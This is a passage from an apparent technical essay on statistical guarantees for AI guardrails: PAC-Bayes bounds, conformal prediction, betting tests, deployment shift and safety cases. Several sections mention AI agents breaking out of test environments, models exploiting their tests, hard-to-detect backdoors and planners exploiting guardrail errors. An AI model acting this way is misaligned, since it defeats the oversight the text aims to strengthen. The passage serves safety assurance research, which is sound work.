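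The number n must also count independent trials. Test authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model tends to pass or fail them together. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters. An evaluation tool raised no false alarms on 20 components that had nothing wrong with them, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting each component once per operating regime gives 0 out of 54 and lowers the limit to 5.4%. The protocol bases its safety claim on the 20 components.

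Developers' published figures rarely allow this calculation. Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts for Claude 2 but sampled five responses to each prompt, so Kaur could not recover the harm rate per response, which is the rate users face. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how developers report zero or near-zero results. In the selected documents, OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, Anthropic's counted tasks with 30 attempts each, and Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used as n in the 3/n rule.

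A test that is better at detecting a capability can replace a large number of prompts. In Kaur's example, a team of attackers succeeds nine times in ten against models that have a dangerous capability and one time in ten against models that lack it. One failed campaign then cuts the odds of the capability by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful result to get equally strong evidence that a harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. The team must measure its success rate on a model known to have the capability, though, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes that figure. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because each prompt builds on the last.

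Agents that can retry create another problem. If 300 clean runs bound the success rate of a harmful plan at 1% per attempt, an agent with 1,000 independent attempts could still be almost certain to succeed at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) shows that a clean record bounds the risk from repeated attempts only when combined with a model of what the agent loses with each failure, such as whether it must start again from the beginning. An auditor would also have to check that model.

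Some Bayesians object to relying on upper bounds at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on medical statistics, warns that conservative bounds may backfire in later decisions and calls it "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose one corridor has 300 clean runs and another has 15 collisions in 3,000. The upper bounds are 1% and about 0.8%, so an engineer who compared bounds would choose the corridor where robots have collided. An upper bound therefore suits a certificate but is a poor way to choose between routes. A uniform prior puts the expected rate in the clean corridor at only 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" choice, gives half that, and the paper notes that such priors can give conflicting advice.

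### PAC-Bayes bounds

The 3/n rule applies to one system that the engineers chose before the test. If they test 20 versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the bound, each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. They can correct for this by splitting the 5% allowance equally among the versions, which raises the bound to ln(400)/n, or about 6/n. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this correction to very large collections of predictors by giving them unequal shares. These bounds let a developer use the same examples for training and certification.

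Suppose the engineers allow an error probability of δ = 0.01. Before seeing the data, they give every predictor they can describe in L bits a share of 2^−L of that allowance. The shares add up to at most one if no description is the beginning of another. Training then produces a predictor with a 1,000-bit description that makes no errors on a million independent examples. A predictor with true error rate p does that with probability at most e^(−1,000,000p). Setting this equal to the predictor's share of the allowance gives

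p = (1,000 × ln 2 + ln 100) / 1,000,000 = (693.1 + 4.6) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.07%.

The chance is at most 1% that even one predictor makes no errors on the data while its true error rate exceeds its own limit. So, with 99% confidence, the engineers' predictor errs on at most about 0.07% of new cases from the same source. This holds however they chose it, even if they tried millions of candidates on the same examples.

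The general bound also covers predictors that make some errors. Let π be the prior, a distribution over predictors that the developer fixes before seeing the data. Let ρ be the distribution over predictors that she ends up with, which the literature calls the posterior even though it need not come from Bayes' rule. R̂(ρ) is its average loss on the n training examples, and R(ρ) is its expected loss on a new one. If the examples are i.i.d. and the loss lies between zero and one, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ at once,

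kl(R̂(ρ) ‖ R(ρ)) ≤ [KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln((2 + √(2n)) / δ)] / n.

The left side is the KL divergence between two coins whose chances of heads are the training error and the true error. If ρ puts all its weight on one predictor, KL(ρ ‖ π) is the logarithm of one over that predictor's prior weight. In the example this is 693.1, and the general bound gives 0.0705%, almost the same as the direct calculation.

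A poor prior weakens the bound by enlarging the KL term. If the engineers' scheme had needed 10,000 bits to describe the same predictor, the limit would have been about 0.7%. With ten million bits it would have been 99.9%, which statisticians call vacuous because it allows almost any error rate. The bound would still have been true, because the prior only divides the allowed probability of failure among the predictors, and any division is valid. None of the predictors has to be the true theory, and if they are all false, this shows up in the training error. The convergence theorem and the credible-set bound lack this protection against a bad prior.

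The prior must not depend on the examples, however. A developer who adjusted π after looking at them would break the proof.

Ordinary neural networks have far too many bits for this method. A network with eight billion 16-bit weights takes 128 billion bits to describe, and a million examples are far too few to give a useful bound for it. In 2017 Gintare Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for large language models by compressing the changes that training made. Their bounds apply to how well a model predicts the next word.

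Instructions to a model can be short enough without compression. A prompt of 50 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of a million takes about 1,000 bits to encode under a prior that gives every token equal probability. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) observes that such uninformative priors can make the bound vacuous when there are few examples, and uses more informative ones. If a prior that favoured ordinary English needed four bits per token, the limit in the example would fall from 0.07% to about 0.014%.

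### A certificate for safety judges

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply these bounds to language models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe, a role similar to a guardrail. They adapted five existing judges from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, to four sets of labelled examples.

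They froze the original weights and trained a small add-on, called an adaptor, so only the adaptor's description counts towards the KL term. The smallest adaptor for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard has one two-bit number for each of the model's 32 layers and a single 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits. Storing a separate scale for every layer, as earlier methods did, would have taken 576 bits.

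Coding overheads bring the 80 bits to about 97, or 67 nats. With δ = 0.05, a judge with that adaptor that mislabelled 16% of 792 training examples would have a certified error rate of about 35%. The same training error on 300,567 examples would give a certificate of about 17%. These are the sizes of the smallest and largest of the four datasets, and the measured results are similar:

| Dataset | Examples | Certified error rate | Error rate on test data |
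|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

The ranges cover the five judges. On the large dataset, the certificate is close to the measured error, which is impressive for a bound computed from the training data alone. But a tight certificate doesn't mean that a system is reliable. The judges' error rate of one in six, counting both missed harms and false alarms, is far too high for a guardrail that has to catch rare disasters.

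A developer who wanted a PAC-Bayes certificate would also have had to deploy a somewhat worse judge. Adaptors of the usual size had lower test errors on BeaverTails, between 14.0% and 14.6%, but their descriptions were 0.8 to 28 million bits long and all their bounds were vacuous.

Held-out testing avoids that choice, and Lamb and colleagues compared it fairly with PAC-Bayes. On the two smallest datasets, the held-out bound was tighter once they reserved about 10% of the examples for testing. On a dataset of 28,984 examples, 1% was enough. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other. PAC-Bayes therefore helps mainly when labelled data are so scarce that a developer can't set aside a tenth of them for testing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) pursues similar bounds for language models that learn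 from answers a program can check.

The frozen base model is part of the prior, so an auditor of the Lamb certificate would have to verify that the model was never trained on the certification examples. The auditor can check this in the training records. The certificate covers only responses generated by the same model, with the same settings and mix of prompts, as the certification examples.

### Conformal prediction

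Conformal prediction converts the output of any predictor into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It requires exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, and i.i.d. cases are the main example. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state the guarantee as

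P(Y_new ∈ C(X_new)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X_new is the new input, Y_new the true answer, C the prediction set and α the miscoverage rate.

Suppose the robot's world model predicts where a worker will be standing in two seconds. The engineers collect 999 new calibration cases and measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions in each. For a miscoverage rate of 1%, they take the 990th smallest distance. If it is 0.8 metres, they draw a circle of that radius around every future prediction and keep the robot out of it. The worker will be inside the circle at least 99% of the time.

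The new case and the 999 old ones make 1,000 exchangeable cases, so the new distance is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the 990th smallest of the old distances only if its rank is between 991 and 1,000, which has probability 10/1,000. This proof does not depend on how the world model works, but a bad model produces large errors and therefore a large circle.

Conformal prediction can use a Bayesian model's posterior predictive density as its score, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe. If the Bayesian model is right, the resulting prediction sets are, under some technical assumptions, the smallest possible on average. If the prior is wrong, the sets may be needlessly large, but they still contain the true outcome as often as the engineers specified.

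The 1% is an average in two respects, one of which is that it averages over possible sets of calibration cases. About 46% of sets of 999 would produce a circle that misses the worker more than 1% of the time, and about one in twenty would produce a miss rate of roughly 1.6% or higher. An engineer who will use a single calibration set for years can take the 995th smallest distance instead, which gives her at least 95% confidence that her own circle misses at most 1% of the time. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) makes a similar correction for cars that keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, because the controller uses one fixed calibration set while it drives. Its formula is simple but would need about 15,000 cases to support the same claim.

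The more serious weakness is that the guarantee holds only on average over new cases. The constant-rate model from the discussion of misspecified priors puts the risk of harm at 0.5% in every context, although all the harm occurs in one. With α at 1%, its conformal set would almost always contain only "no harm". That answer is right 99.5% of the time, so the guarantee holds, but it is wrong half the time in the dangerous context.

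Engineers can set a blocking threshold using harmful cases alone. They would collect 999 past actions that ended in harm, find the tenth-lowest harm probability the predictor gave them, and block every action at or above that level. If a new harmful action is exchangeable with the old ones, it gets through at most 1% of the time. With the constant-rate model, this rule would block every action, because the model can't distinguish harmful actions from safe ones. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot controller with this type of threshold. Its calibration set contains trajectories in which the robot spilled a bottle, and the threshold determines when a fallback controller takes over.

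### Why coverage cannot hold for each individual case

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her predictions could be right for 95% of all patients and wrong for every patient under 25. Each patient would prefer a prediction that has a 95% chance of being right for someone exactly like them.

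No method can guarantee coverage at each individual input for every possible data distribution and still give useful prediction intervals. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that any method with this guarantee at almost every input has intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose individual probability is zero. When inputs vary continuously, the exact same input never appears twice. Finite data therefore can't rule out an abrupt change in responses at that one point, and an interval that allows for any change must be infinitely wide.

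The same obstacle affects probabilities of harm. The chance of harm in a given context is a conditional mean, the average of a yes-or-no outcome over repetitions of that context. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for conditional means. An engineer who wants a guaranteed risk estimate for each action must therefore assume something about how risk varies between similar situations. A prior over theories is one such assumption, and it allows the Bayesian approach to make claims about individual actions.

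A weaker goal is to reach a chosen coverage rate in every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of the cases. Barber and colleagues show that running an ordinary conformal method at a stricter level achieves this, and that no method that works for every distribution does much better. For 95% coverage in every subgroup of at least a tenth of the population, an engineer has to run the method at 99.5% coverage overall. To keep misses to at most 1% in every context that makes up at least one case in a million, she needs an overall miss rate of one in 100 million. This requires at least 99,999,999 calibration cases, because with fewer the prediction set has to include every possible answer.

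A guarantee takes much less data if it only has to cover contexts that somebody has named. With 99 calibration cases that combine the heavy load and the aisle with the broken light, the engineers could guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% for that combination, but they would have to know that it deserved separate treatment.

Conformal methods are already used with language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists work that applies them to limit toxic output, improve factual accuracy and decide when a weak judge should refer a case to a stronger one. Its own oversight algorithm uses a variant that drops the assumption of exchangeability and controls the long-run average risk, which can still permit serious harm early on.

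### Betting against the predictor

Held-out tests and conformal sets need a batch of cases that resemble one another, whereas a betting test can follow a predictor case by case for as long as anyone likes. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes this test as a game in which a forecaster announces probabilities for the next outcome. A sceptic then buys a ticket whose payoff depends on the outcome, at a price equal to its expected payoff under those probabilities. She starts with one unit of money, never borrows, and reinvests everything she has.

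The auditor's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one under the hypothesis being tested, no matter when she stops. By Ville's inequality, if she rejects the forecaster when her wealth reaches 1/α, the probability of a false alarm is at most α, however often she checks. A threshold of 100 therefore keeps that probability to at most 1%.

Suppose a predictor puts the chance of harm at 1% in every case, and the true chance is 5%. The best bet against it, if the sceptic suspects the true figure, is the likelihood ratio. Each harm multiplies her wealth by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each harmless case multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Under the predictor's own probabilities the bet is fair, because 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 is one. Under the true ones, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

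0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0413

per case. Reaching 100 requires a gain of ln 100, or 4.61, which takes about 112 cases on average. (The real average is some 15 cases higher, because the last harm usually carries her wealth past 100.) She then rejects the predictor at the 1% level.

The data need not be i.i.d., and the sceptic needs no theory of how the predictor works. She only has to place each bet before seeing the outcome. If she guesses the wrong alternative, her wealth grows more slowly or shrinks, but the risk of a false alarm stays below 1%. The earlier test of a developer's claimed prior weight worked the same way, with the auditor's rival forecast as the bet.

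This also explains why a betting test can refute a predictor's calibration but never prove it. Suppose the predictor again says 1% everywhere, but harm occurs half the time in a context that makes up 2% of cases and never elsewhere, so the overall rate really is 1%. A sceptic who bets on some other constant rate will tend to lose money, however long she plays. A sceptic who bets on a 50% rate in that context multiplies her wealth by 50 at each harm and roughly halves it at each visit without harm. She usually reaches 100 times her starting wealth at the second harm, which takes about four visits to the context, or 200 cases overall. If no sceptic has become rich, the predictor may be calibrated, or nobody may have bet on the context where it fails.

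*Bet on Features* (2026) formalizes this for predictors that forecast quantiles, such as the level that a loss will stay below 95% of the time. Its requirements range from calibration on average over all cases, the weakest, to calibration with respect to every feature in a chosen list, the strongest. A successful bet on any one of these features refutes the strongest requirement, but a failure can go undetected if the list omits the relevant feature.

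### Betting that a system is safe

An auditor can bet against the hypothesis that a system has at least a 1% chance of causing harm in each case. If she stakes all her wealth on "no harm" each time, every harmless case multiplies it by 1/0.99. After 459 harmless cases, her wealth reaches 100 times its starting value, which is enough to reject the hypothesis with 99% confidence. Held-out testing requires the same number of cases for a 99% confidence bound of 1%. But a single harm leaves her with nothing. If she stakes half her wealth each time instead, she needs about 915 harmless cases, plus about 138 more for each harm. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that the chance of harm was below 1% in at least some of the cases. It shows that the overall rate is below 1% only if the rate is steady.

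Several proposals from 2026 put this into AI systems:

- *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) decides when a language model trained by reinforcement learning may act on its answer. The system samples five answers to each question, takes the majority answer, and uses the share that agree as a confidence score. It runs a separate betting test for each of 15 confidence thresholds, against the hypothesis that acting above that threshold is too risky.
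- *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) considers systems in which one program generates answers and another checks them. The system releases an answer only when the evidence reaches 1/α, so if the hypothesis under test is true, it ever does so with probability at most α. The checker can be a black box, since the method first turns its scores into valid statistical evidence.
- *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor choose each new test in the light of earlier results and stop at any time. An ordinary significance test would lose its validity under such treatment.

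*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) is the most relevant to world models. It estimates an average, such as a robot's success rate, by betting against every candidate value at once and keeping those against which the bettor's wealth stays below 1/α. The remaining values form a confidence sequence. The bettor may use simulators to choose bets. A good simulator makes the sequence narrow quickly, while a bad one leaves it wide but still valid. A Scientist AI predictor could replace the simulators, with its forecasts guiding the bets and only the recorded outcomes counting as evidence.

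These papers prove that their error rates hold under stated conditions, but how quickly the bets pay off on real failures of advanced AI systems is an empirical question that depends on how common those failures are. At 0.0413 nats per case, the sceptic in the example needed relatively few cases. If the predicted risk were one in a million and the true risk five in a million, she would need more than a million cases on average.

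### Six guarantees against four tests

Only the two Bayesian guarantees cover every individual action. The other four apply to the network itself, but they cover rare contexts only if someone thinks to test them. A developer can combine the two kinds by using the trained predictor to supply the conformal scores and the bets. Errors in the predictor's prior then reduce efficiency but do not affect validity.

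| Guarantee | Figure at the actual sample size | Assumptions to audit | Applies to the deployed system | Queries covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence theorem | None | True theory has prior weight, i.i.d. data; nobody can check the first | No, only to P_n | All actions, but only beyond an unknown sample size |
| Credible-set bound | Yes, at all sample sizes at once | True theory has prior weight; nobody can check it | No, only to P_n | All actions at once |
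| Held-out testing | Yes, about 3/n after a clean record | Independent cases, system fixed before the test; records can show both | Yes, as tested | Average over the tested mix of cases |
| PAC-Bayes bound | Yes, but vacuous for large descriptions | i.i.d. data, prior fixed before the data; records can show both | Yes, if the developer deploys the compressed version | Average over the training mix of cases |
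| Conformal prediction | Yes, exact for any number of calibration cases | Exchangeable cases; partly checkable | Yes, including its prediction sets | Average over cases, or over each group named in advance |
| Betting test | Yes, at all sample sizes at once | Each bet placed before its outcome; records can show it | Yes, while in use | Only those that the bets single out; can refute calibration, never prove it |

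## What can a safety argument rest on once the system is deployed?

Most guarantees that don't depend on the prior assume that the cases a system meets in use resemble those in its record. This assumption is usually false for a guardrail, because its surroundings change, the agent it screens chooses which actions to propose, and people react to its decisions.

### How deployment differs from the test

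Suppose the warehouse robot makes 30,000 supervised runs without a collision, which by the 3/n rule bounds its failure rate at one in 10,000. Its guardrail has one flaw. When the floor is wet and a ceiling light is broken, it allows a manoeuvre that ends in a collision half the time. These conditions occur together once in 10,000 runs in the test warehouse, so the true failure rate is one in 20,000 and the bound is correct. The company then sends the unchanged robot to an older building, where they occur together once in 100 runs. The failure rate there is one in 200, fifty times the certified limit.

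Developers meet this problem in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that such shifts will occur, because using powerful AI tends to create unprecedented situations.

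An agent that chooses its own actions can make a rare error common. Suppose an AI planner considers 1,000 routes for each delivery, ten of which are dangerous, and the guardrail wrongly allows each dangerous route 1% of the time. In random testing, about one route in 10,000 will be both dangerous and allowed. But if the dangerous routes are also the fastest, the planner will take one whenever the guardrail allows at least one, even if the planner has no goal of causing harm and no information about the guardrail. If the guardrail's errors are independent, that happens on 9.6% of deliveries, nearly a thousand times the rate in random testing.

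A deliberate attacker can do better by learning from each refusal. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day. In the extreme case, someone could plant a backdoor in a model and make it cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. No amount of ordinary testing would be likely to find it.

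Predictions can also change what they predict. If warehouse workers learn that the guardrail stops the robot whenever it predicts a collision, they may start to cross in front of it. A 1% risk estimate learned from logs in which workers kept their distance could then be too low. Conversely, if a manager closes an aisle after a correct warning, no collision follows and the warning looks like a mistake. The guardrail's decisions also leave gaps in the record, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done.

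The 2026 Scientist AI guardrail accounts for some of this, because the risk added by releasing an answer includes the workers' reaction. But its risk estimate approximates P_n, and before anyone has used such a guardrail, the data contain little about how people behave around one.

### What weighted and adaptive methods recover

In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to a known change in the mix of inputs. The engineer weights each calibration case by how many times as common that kind of case is in deployment as in calibration, then takes a weighted percentile of the errors. If wet floors make up 10% of her 999 calibration cases and 50% of the cases in the new building, each wet case has a weight of 5 and each dry case a weight of 0.56. The 99% guarantee then applies to the new building, but with less precision, because the weighted cases carry about as much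 information as 360 ordinary ones.

If a context goes from one case in a million to one in a hundred, its weight is 10,000. The calibration set almost certainly contains no such case, and the method returns a set containing every possible answer whenever the context comes up. The guarantee still holds, but the guardrail has to block the action.

The engineer must know these weights or estimate them well. The relationship between context and outcome must also stay the same, so that a wet floor is as slippery in the new building as in the old one. A searching agent makes the weights unreliable, because the mix of cases depends on what it tries next. People who react to predictions change the relationship between context and outcome. A cruder version of the same correction applies to held-out tests. If no context becomes more than 100 times as common, the failure rate can rise at most a hundredfold.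 For the older building, this gives a limit of one in 100, which is correct but much too high to be reassuring.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about how the cases arise. It adjusts the method's setting after every outcome:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the miss rate the engineer sets for case t, err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. If she starts at the target of 1% and sets γ to 0.01, the average miss rate over T cases differs from 1% by at most 100/T. After 100,000 cases, the average is within a tenth of a percentage point of the target, even if an adversary chose every case.

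Adaptive conformal inference requires someone to observe each outcome before the next prediction, and the system must be free to give a useless answer. With a step size of 0.01, a single miss lowers the allowed miss rate from 1% to 0.01%. No finite circle around the worker can guarantee that rate with 999 calibration cases, so the robot has to stand still for the next nine cases. The more basic limitation is that the method corrects itself only after a miss, which is too late if a single miss would be a catastrophe. About 1,000 misses in 100,000 cases would satisfy the guarantee, even if they all happened in the same dangerous context.

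### Why testing cannot reach the rates wanted

Even if deployment matched the test exactly, a system at the certified limit of one harm in 10,000 actions would cause about 100 harms in a million actions. The true rate could be zero, but a system with a rate of one in 30,000 has a 37% chance of passing the same test and would cause about 33 harms in a million actions.

To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any harm in m deployed actions is at most ε, a developer needs about 3m/ε tests without a harm. For a million actions and a 1% chance, that is 300 million tests. At the same 1% chance, a system that takes ten million actions a day for a year would need about 1.1 trillion tests, which would take 300 years at the rate the system acts in deployment.

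Many catastrophic harms are also impossible to test for directly. Engineers can put dummies in a robot's path, but nobody can release a pathogen to find out whether a guardrail was right to block it. Tests for such harms must use simulations or harmless stand-ins, so their value depends on how well those represent the real thing. A developer who makes claims about catastrophes therefore needs some model of the world, even if she never states it.

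### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to be explicit. Their framework, guaranteed safe AI, grades the world model, safety specification and verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models range from Level 0, which means no explicit model, to Level 5. The right-hand column applies this scale to the warehouse.

| Level | World model | Example for the robot |
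|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, which developers test by checking that it gives enough credence to human-made ones | A Scientist AI predictor |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A traffic model of the aisles that safety engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | A braking model derived from mechanics |
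| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The controller never issues a speed command above 1 m/s |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee at Level 0 to a proof that people can read and check at Level 10. Probabilistic inference with asymptotic convergence is at Level 6. Level 8 adds a bound for a finite amount of computation, and Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, the best-known advocate of convergence guarantees, write that strong guarantees need Level 8 or above, so asymptotic convergence alone is not enough. The credible-set bound of 2024 would probably qualify for Level 9 if a developer could compute the exact posterior.

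One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the dangerous AI might have an accurate model that the guardrail lacks.

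If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification relative to the model, then the system meets its specification in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million, this gives a guarantee of about 37% over a million steps. The guarantee depends on ε, and the developer still has to find evidence for its value.

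Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, objects that a model of physics will not be enough, because most of the consequences people worry about arise through human society. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that an accurate and readable model of human behaviour may not be achievable. They propose specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check all of them.

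Worden also argues that nobody can extrapolate from tests without a simple theory of the device. His example is a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. After 120 correct answers, an engineer knows only that those 120 entries are right. Worden thinks a neural network has the same problem, and concludes that world models should consist of conventional software or symbolic AI. The comparison is too pessimistic about average performance, because networks generalise far better than an arbitrary table. It is harder to dismiss for rare cases, and it applies directly to a Level 2 world model, which is itself a neural network.

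### Smaller claims that someone can check

One response is to restrict the system to a domain simple enough to model. Worden's example is the steam locomotive, whose safety case can ignore streets, fields and beaches because it almost never leaves the rails. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such restrictions reduce generality, which is a problem for Scientist AI because it is supposed to answer almost any question. A restricted system can also leave its domain without anyone noticing. The self-driving car design by Dalrymple and colleagues therefore includes monitors that check the model's assumptions during driving and hand over to a backup system when an assumption fails. A developer can also combine audited models of the machinery with learned models of the people around it.

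A safety argument can also rest on a worst-case claim about every model in an explicit set, which requires no prior or probabilities. Suppose engineers assume that workers may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes to a stop in one more second. In that time it covers 1 metre and a worker covers up to 3. If the robot starts to react whenever anyone comes within 4 metres, it will be stationary before contact, however the workers move within that speed limit.

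The argument needs the set to include what actually happens. A worker on an electric scooter at 6 metres per second would be outside it. Including her would raise the required distance to 10 metres, and a robot in a busy aisle might then never move. A credible set has the same trade-off between coverage and usefulness, but an auditor can measure how fast people move in a warehouse, and nobody can measure the prior weight of the true theory.

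A safety argument is easier to make when the system can abstain and switch to a safe fallback, because the argument then rests on a simpler system. For example, the Scientist AI guardrail can trigger a fallback policy, such as stopping, when it withholds a prediction. However, a system that has missed a hazard will not detect that it should abstain. Having a separate system make the same check partly addresses this. If two components each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. Showing that rate by testing alone would take 300 million tests without a failure.

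Independence is hard to show. If 1% of the guardrail's failures come from a cause that also disables the backup, such as a gap in logs that both were trained on, the joint failure rate is about one in a million, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. Published figures for layered safeguards rarely show how often the safeguards fail together. According to the forum post *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, OpenAI reported that post-training prevented bad outputs on 88% and 97% of inputs in two test sets, and that a separate monitor scored 84% on another. Multiplying the higher post-training miss rate, 12%, by the monitor's 16% would suggest that about 2% of bad requests get past both. But the figures come from different test sets, and a user who rewords a request to defeat one safeguard may well defeat the other. The post describes the assumption that users won't find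 lasting ways around the safeguards as the weakest part of OpenAI's argument.

Developers can also keep testing after release, which at least draws evidence from the real mix of cases. A betting test lets them check the results as often as they like. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the main objection after AI models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet: "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough."

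A gradual release limits the damage, but less than one might hope. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, a system that has completed n actions without harm has roughly a 50% chance of causing at least one harm in the next n. To keep that chance to 1%, the developer could increase the total number of actions by only about 1% at each stage. In practice, the developer can count something more frequent than the harm, such as near misses, and stop the release when they rise. This works if near misses precede the harm. Engineers know from experience that they precede collisions, but would have to argue that they precede harm from an AI system that conceals what it is doing.

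### What a safety case is

Because no single kind of evidence is enough, safety engineers combine several in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to build one for advanced AI. The developer defines the unacceptable outcomes, breaks the system into subsystems, and argues that each subsystem has an acceptably low probability of causing such an outcome, first alone and then by interacting with the others. A flow chart shows which claims support which. The developer can also assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk.

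Developers began to take the idea more seriously after AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

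The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures that include penalising models that exploit their tests, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, keeping tamper-proof records, and installing monitors that can pause a run. These are all procedures or measurements, and they cover only training. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a process that includes safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment, its tendency to do what people intend.

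In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a more theoretical safety case for an AI research agent trained through debate, in which a second AI points out flaws in the agent's answers. The case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, good debaters are mostly honest, the agent will not become much less honest during deployment, and the deployment can tolerate some errors. A theorem about training could not settle the last two, because they are about deployment.

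Outsiders so far have few ways to check such arguments. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of independent verification and of safety evidence before release. The Institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published perplexity values come from internal code that third parties can't verify, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

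### A safety case for a Bayesian guardrail

Suppose the engineers want to let the warehouse robot make 1,000 moves without supervision. Their guardrail uses the 2024 credible-set rule and estimates the worst harm probability with a trained network. It allows a move only if the estimate is below one in 200,000, which is half the intended limit of one in 100,000. The percentages for claims that rest on judgement are illustrative guesses.

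| Claim | Evidence | Chance that it is false | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Harm" in the model means that the robot strikes a person, and the sensors record every strike | Review of the definition, staged strikes with dummies | 1% | Measurement and judgement |
| 2. The prior gives the true theory at least the weight that the cutoff α assumes | Length of the best known theories, an auditor's failed attempts to refute the weight | 5% | Judgement |
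| 3. If claims 1 and 2 hold, the exact credible set always contains the true theory | Proposition 4.5, with δ = 0.001 | 0.1% | Theorem |
| 4. On the moves that the planner proposes, the network's worst-case estimate is at least half the exact one | Comparison with exact answers on small problems, searches for missing theories | 10% | Measurement and judgement |
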